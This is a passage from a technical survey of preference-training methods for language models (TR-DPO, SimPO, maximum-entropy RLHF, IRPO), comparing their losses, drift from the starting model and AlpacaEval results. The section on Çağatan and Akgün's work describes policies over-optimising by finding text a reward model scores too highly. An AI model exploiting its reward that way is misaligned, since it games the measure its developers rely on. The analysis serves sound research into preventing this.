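A hard update resets the relative margin to zero. If β = 0.05 and Δ has reached 60, the gradient weight on a pair has dropped to 0.05, and the update brings it back to 0.5. The reference model limits how far the policy moves between updates, but nothing limits its total distance from the starting model. With exact training between updates, each update would add another factor of exp(r/β), and the policy would eventually give only the highest-reward response.

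DPO's quality usually falls at a large KL, so it seems odd that this should reduce over-optimisation. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that the harm comes from moving probability to responses outside the data, not from distance itself. They suggest that this happens partly because the DPO loss flattens as Δ grows, which makes it hard for training to reverse a fall in the probability of chosen responses. Resetting the reference restores the loss's curvature.

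The curvature argument is incomplete because an equal fall in the chosen and rejected log-probabilities leaves the DPO loss unchanged, before or after a reset. It also doesn't explain why the method is sensitive to α. If the policy moves at a steady rate, the soft reference trails it by about nine steps at α = 0.1 and a quarter of a step at α = 0.8. Both lags are short compared with the roughly 480 steps in an epoch of UltraFeedback, so Δ should stay near zero in both cases. Yet the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B was 17.2% at α = 0.1 and 27.3% at α = 0.8.

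The outcome is better supported than the explanation. In a toy problem, a small recurrent network was trained on a single preference pair, so seven of the nine possible sequences were not in the data. Averaged over 100 runs, DPO moved some probability to those seven, while both versions of TR-DPO moved probability away from them.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared the methods at equal KL from the starting model, using Pythia 2.8B and Anthropic's dialogues. TR-DPO at β = 0.03 ended up as far from the starting model as DPO at β = 0.01. At that distance, GPT-4 rated TR-DPO's answers higher for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness, and the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses had fallen less. Over a range of β, the two methods scored about the same at low KL, but DPO's scores began to fall earlier as KL increased. Lowering β in ordinary DPO therefore did not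 reproduce TR-DPO's benefit, although these ratings cover only 150 provocative prompts.

Updating the reference model too often can make TR-DPO perform worse than DPO. On the same data, TR-DPO with an update every 512 steps won 42% of comparisons with DPO and lost 34%, but with an update every 64 steps it won 30% and lost 51%. Training became unstable at α = 0.9 or with fewer than 16 steps between updates. The best interval depended on the model, and for Llama-3-8B it was 32 steps.

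The largest reported gain is for the base version of Llama-3-8B, where hard updates raised the length-controlled win rate from DPO's 18.2% to 27.7%. This comparison warrants some caution because Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO figure from the SimPO paper instead of running DPO themselves, and they used the update interval that scored highest on this benchmark in their own sweep.

### Removing the reference model

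Deleting the reference margin from the DPO loss leaves

−log σ(β · policy margin).

Liu and colleagues proved that this loss corresponds to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, whose objective is the average reward plus β times the policy's entropy. The optimal policy is proportional to exp(r/β). For a fixed set of responses, this is the same as DPO with a reference model that assigns equal probability to each response.

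At β = 1, the loss is the first term of the compositional EXPO loss, and its optimum is the preference-proportional policy. But without EXPO's penalty, the loss doesn't keep the policy close to the starting model on unlabelled responses, and with one label per pair it again has no minimum.

A uniform reference is also a poor model of language, because it puts nearly all its probability on long, meaningless texts. When Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with a uniform reference, it scored 12.8% on AlpacaEval 2, against 16.3% for DPO, and its answers were twice as long. The best β was 100. At that value, a pair's gradient vanishes once the chosen response is slightly more likely than the rejected one, so training mostly corrects wrong rankings.

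Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, make two additions to the reference-free loss. They divide each response's log-probability by its length in tokens, |y|, and subtract a target margin γ:

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ ).

The reward of a response is now β times its average log-probability per token, which is close to the quantity that guides text generation. Dividing by length also removes an incentive to inflate the probability of long responses. Without this division, a long chosen response starts with a much lower total log-probability than a short rejected one, and training has to make up the whole difference.

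Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5, compared with DPO's 0.01. The two are similar in practice, because a β of 2.5 multiplies the total log-probability of a 250-token response by 0.01.

### What limits drift in SimPO

With β = 2.5 and a target margin of γ = 1.2, a pair whose responses have equal average log-probabilities starts with a gradient weight of 0.77, compared with 0.5 if γ were zero. The weight falls to 0.5 at the target margin, where the tokens of the chosen response are on average about 1.6 times as likely as those of the rejected one. Training continues to widen the gap beyond that point, as it does in DPO. A larger γ therefore makes the policy move further, and Meng and colleagues found that quality improved with γ at first and then declined.

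They report that the KL divergence from the starting model still stays low, and attribute this to a small learning rate, varied training data and the natural robustness of language models. As with DPO, a good starting model and a short training run also help.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether the entropy term could replace a KL penalty. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using online reinforcement learning and a learned reward model. One set of runs used the usual KL penalty, and the other used a length-normalised entropy bonus instead.

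At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, training with the KL penalty was stable, but every model trained with the entropy bonus soon over-optimised. The 1-billion-parameter model became stable at 10⁻⁷, but it did just as well at that rate without the entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised even at 5 × 10⁻⁸ and never improved on its starting point. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was stable at 10⁻⁷, so over-optimisation did not consistently worsen with model size, although each setting was run only once.

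The entropy bonus tended to rise in the runs that went wrong and fall in the stable ones, so entropy did not prevent the policy from exploiting the reward model. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO succeeds offline because the fixed dataset and the target margin stabilise it. The dataset is the more convincing explanation, given how γ affects the gradient. In online training, the policy can find text that the reward model scores too highly and then produce more of it. SimPO never scores new text, so a short run is less likely to go wrong in this way, but a longer one still might.

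### A learned margin in place of the reference

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *IRPO* that the reference model should be better than the starting model. They imagine a winning policy, π_w, that generated all the chosen responses and a losing policy, π_l, that generated all the rejected ones. Their objective penalises reverse KL from π_w and subtracts β log π_l from the reward to steer the trained policy away from poor responses.

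Neither of these policies is available, but the loss needs only their ratio. A discriminator, a model trained to tell chosen responses from rejected ones, can estimate it. If the discriminator gives a response the probability d of being a chosen one, then π_w/π_l is d/(1 − d). Writing ℓ for the logarithm of this ratio, the loss is

−log σ( β[policy margin − (ℓ_w − ℓ_l)] ).

This is the DPO loss with the discriminator's margin in place of the reference margin. It also resembles SimPO without length normalisation, except that the target margin varies from pair to pair and needs no tuning. Jang and colleagues also offer a length-normalised version.

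The objective provides less of an anchor than its KL term suggests. Collecting the terms gives

average of [r + β log(π_w/π_l)] + β · entropy,

which is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with an adjusted reward. A reference model makes nonsense unlikely because it rarely writes nonsense. The ratio π_w/π_l does not do this, since the winning and losing policies may both be equally unlikely to write it.

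If the pairs in the running example are independent samples from the reference model, IRPO's optimum at β = 1 is (0.77, 0.20, 0.03), compared with (0.63, 0.32, 0.05) for DPO. As β grows, IRPO's optimum approaches (0.58, 0.31, 0.11) rather than the reference model's (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). A large β therefore brings the policy close to the preference proportions in this example, and the reference model affects the optimum only by determining how often each response appears in the data.

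Jang and colleagues prove that anchoring to the winning policy gives a higher average reward than anchoring to the reference model at the same β. The proof makes the reasonable assumption that better responses are relatively more common under the winning policy. But the resulting policy may be further from the starting model, and DPO could also get a higher reward by using a smaller β. A second result, which justifies the adjustment to the reward, assumes that the reference model never gives a better response a higher probability than a worse one. This doesn't hold for real reference models, which misrank many pairs but not all.

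### Comparisons with similar tuning

In the same experiments, Pan and colleagues tried seven values of β for DPO and twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO, then searched over learning rates for the best settings. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, base (%) | Llama-3.2-3B, instruct (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, base (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
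| Before preference training | 6.1 | 19.0 | 18.6 | 31.2 |
| DPO | 10.5 | 36.3 | 24.8 | 52.2 |
| SimPO | 13.1 | 33.8 | 34.7 | 51.7 |
| Pre-DPO, reference trained with DPO | 12.5 | 39.3 | 27.4 | 53.3 |
| Pre-DPO, reference trained with SimPO | 18.1 | 35.0 | 37.2 | 54.6 |

SimPO did better than DPO when training started from base models and slightly worse when it started from instruction-tuned ones, probably because length normalisation had less to correct in the instruction-tuned models' training data. The base models trained on UltraFeedback's own pairs, in which the two responses differed in length by an average of 47% of the longer one. The instruction-tuned models trained on their own samples, where the average difference was 30% for Llama and 22% for Qwen. SimPO's advantage may therefore come more from normalisation than from removing the reference model. A fair test of the reference model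 would compare SimPO with length-normalised DPO.

The bottom row is also relevant to Hybrid-DPO, whose full recipe used a SimPO-trained reference. In that row, DPO with such a reference beat standard DPO by 7.6 and 12.4 points when training started from the base models, but did 1.3 points worse with the instruction-tuned Llama. A better reference can evidently help a good deal without clipping. Pan and colleagues did not report KL, so their trained policies may also have moved further from the starting model than standard DPO's did.

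Jang and colleagues compared a wider range of methods. The table gives each method's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the hours needed to tune it by trying every setting of β and γ on 16 GPUs. The two Llama columns differ in the reward model that labelled the pairs.

| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PairRM (%) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ArmoRM (%) | Mistral-7B, base (%) | Mistral-7B, instruct (%) | Tuning time (hours) |
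|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.0 | 46.6 | 15.1 | 25.4 | 6 |
| SimPO | 43.5 | 50.7 | 21.8 | 32.8 | 27 |
| IRPO | 40.0 | 48.3 | 12.9 | 28.1 | 11 |
| IRPO, length-normalised | 41.3 | 52.3 | 17.8 | 28.0 | 11 |

SimPO beat DPO throughout, but tuning it meant trying 18 combinations of settings, and its results varied a lot with γ. The length-normalised IRPO beat DPO in every column and SimPO in one. Without normalisation, IRPO did worse than DPO on the Mistral base model, where its answers were nearly twice as long. However, on Arena-Hard, after a correction for style, DPO beat both versions of IRPO on the first Llama dataset (31.7% against 29.1% and 27.6%) and on the instruction-tuned Mistral.

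The tuning times depend on the grids that Jang and colleagues chose. They tried only three values of β for DPO, the lowest being 0.01, but Pan and colleagues found 0.005 best for both of their base models. A wider search would have taken longer and might have narrowed DPO's gap on the Mistral base model.

Keeping the reference model did not reliably protect other abilities either. In the same study, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 78.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before preference training, but only 51.2% after DPO, 56.6% after SimPO and 54.6% after IRPO. The order was different on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, where the score fell from 62.4% to 60.1% with IRPO, 58.1% with DPO and 54.6% with SimPO.
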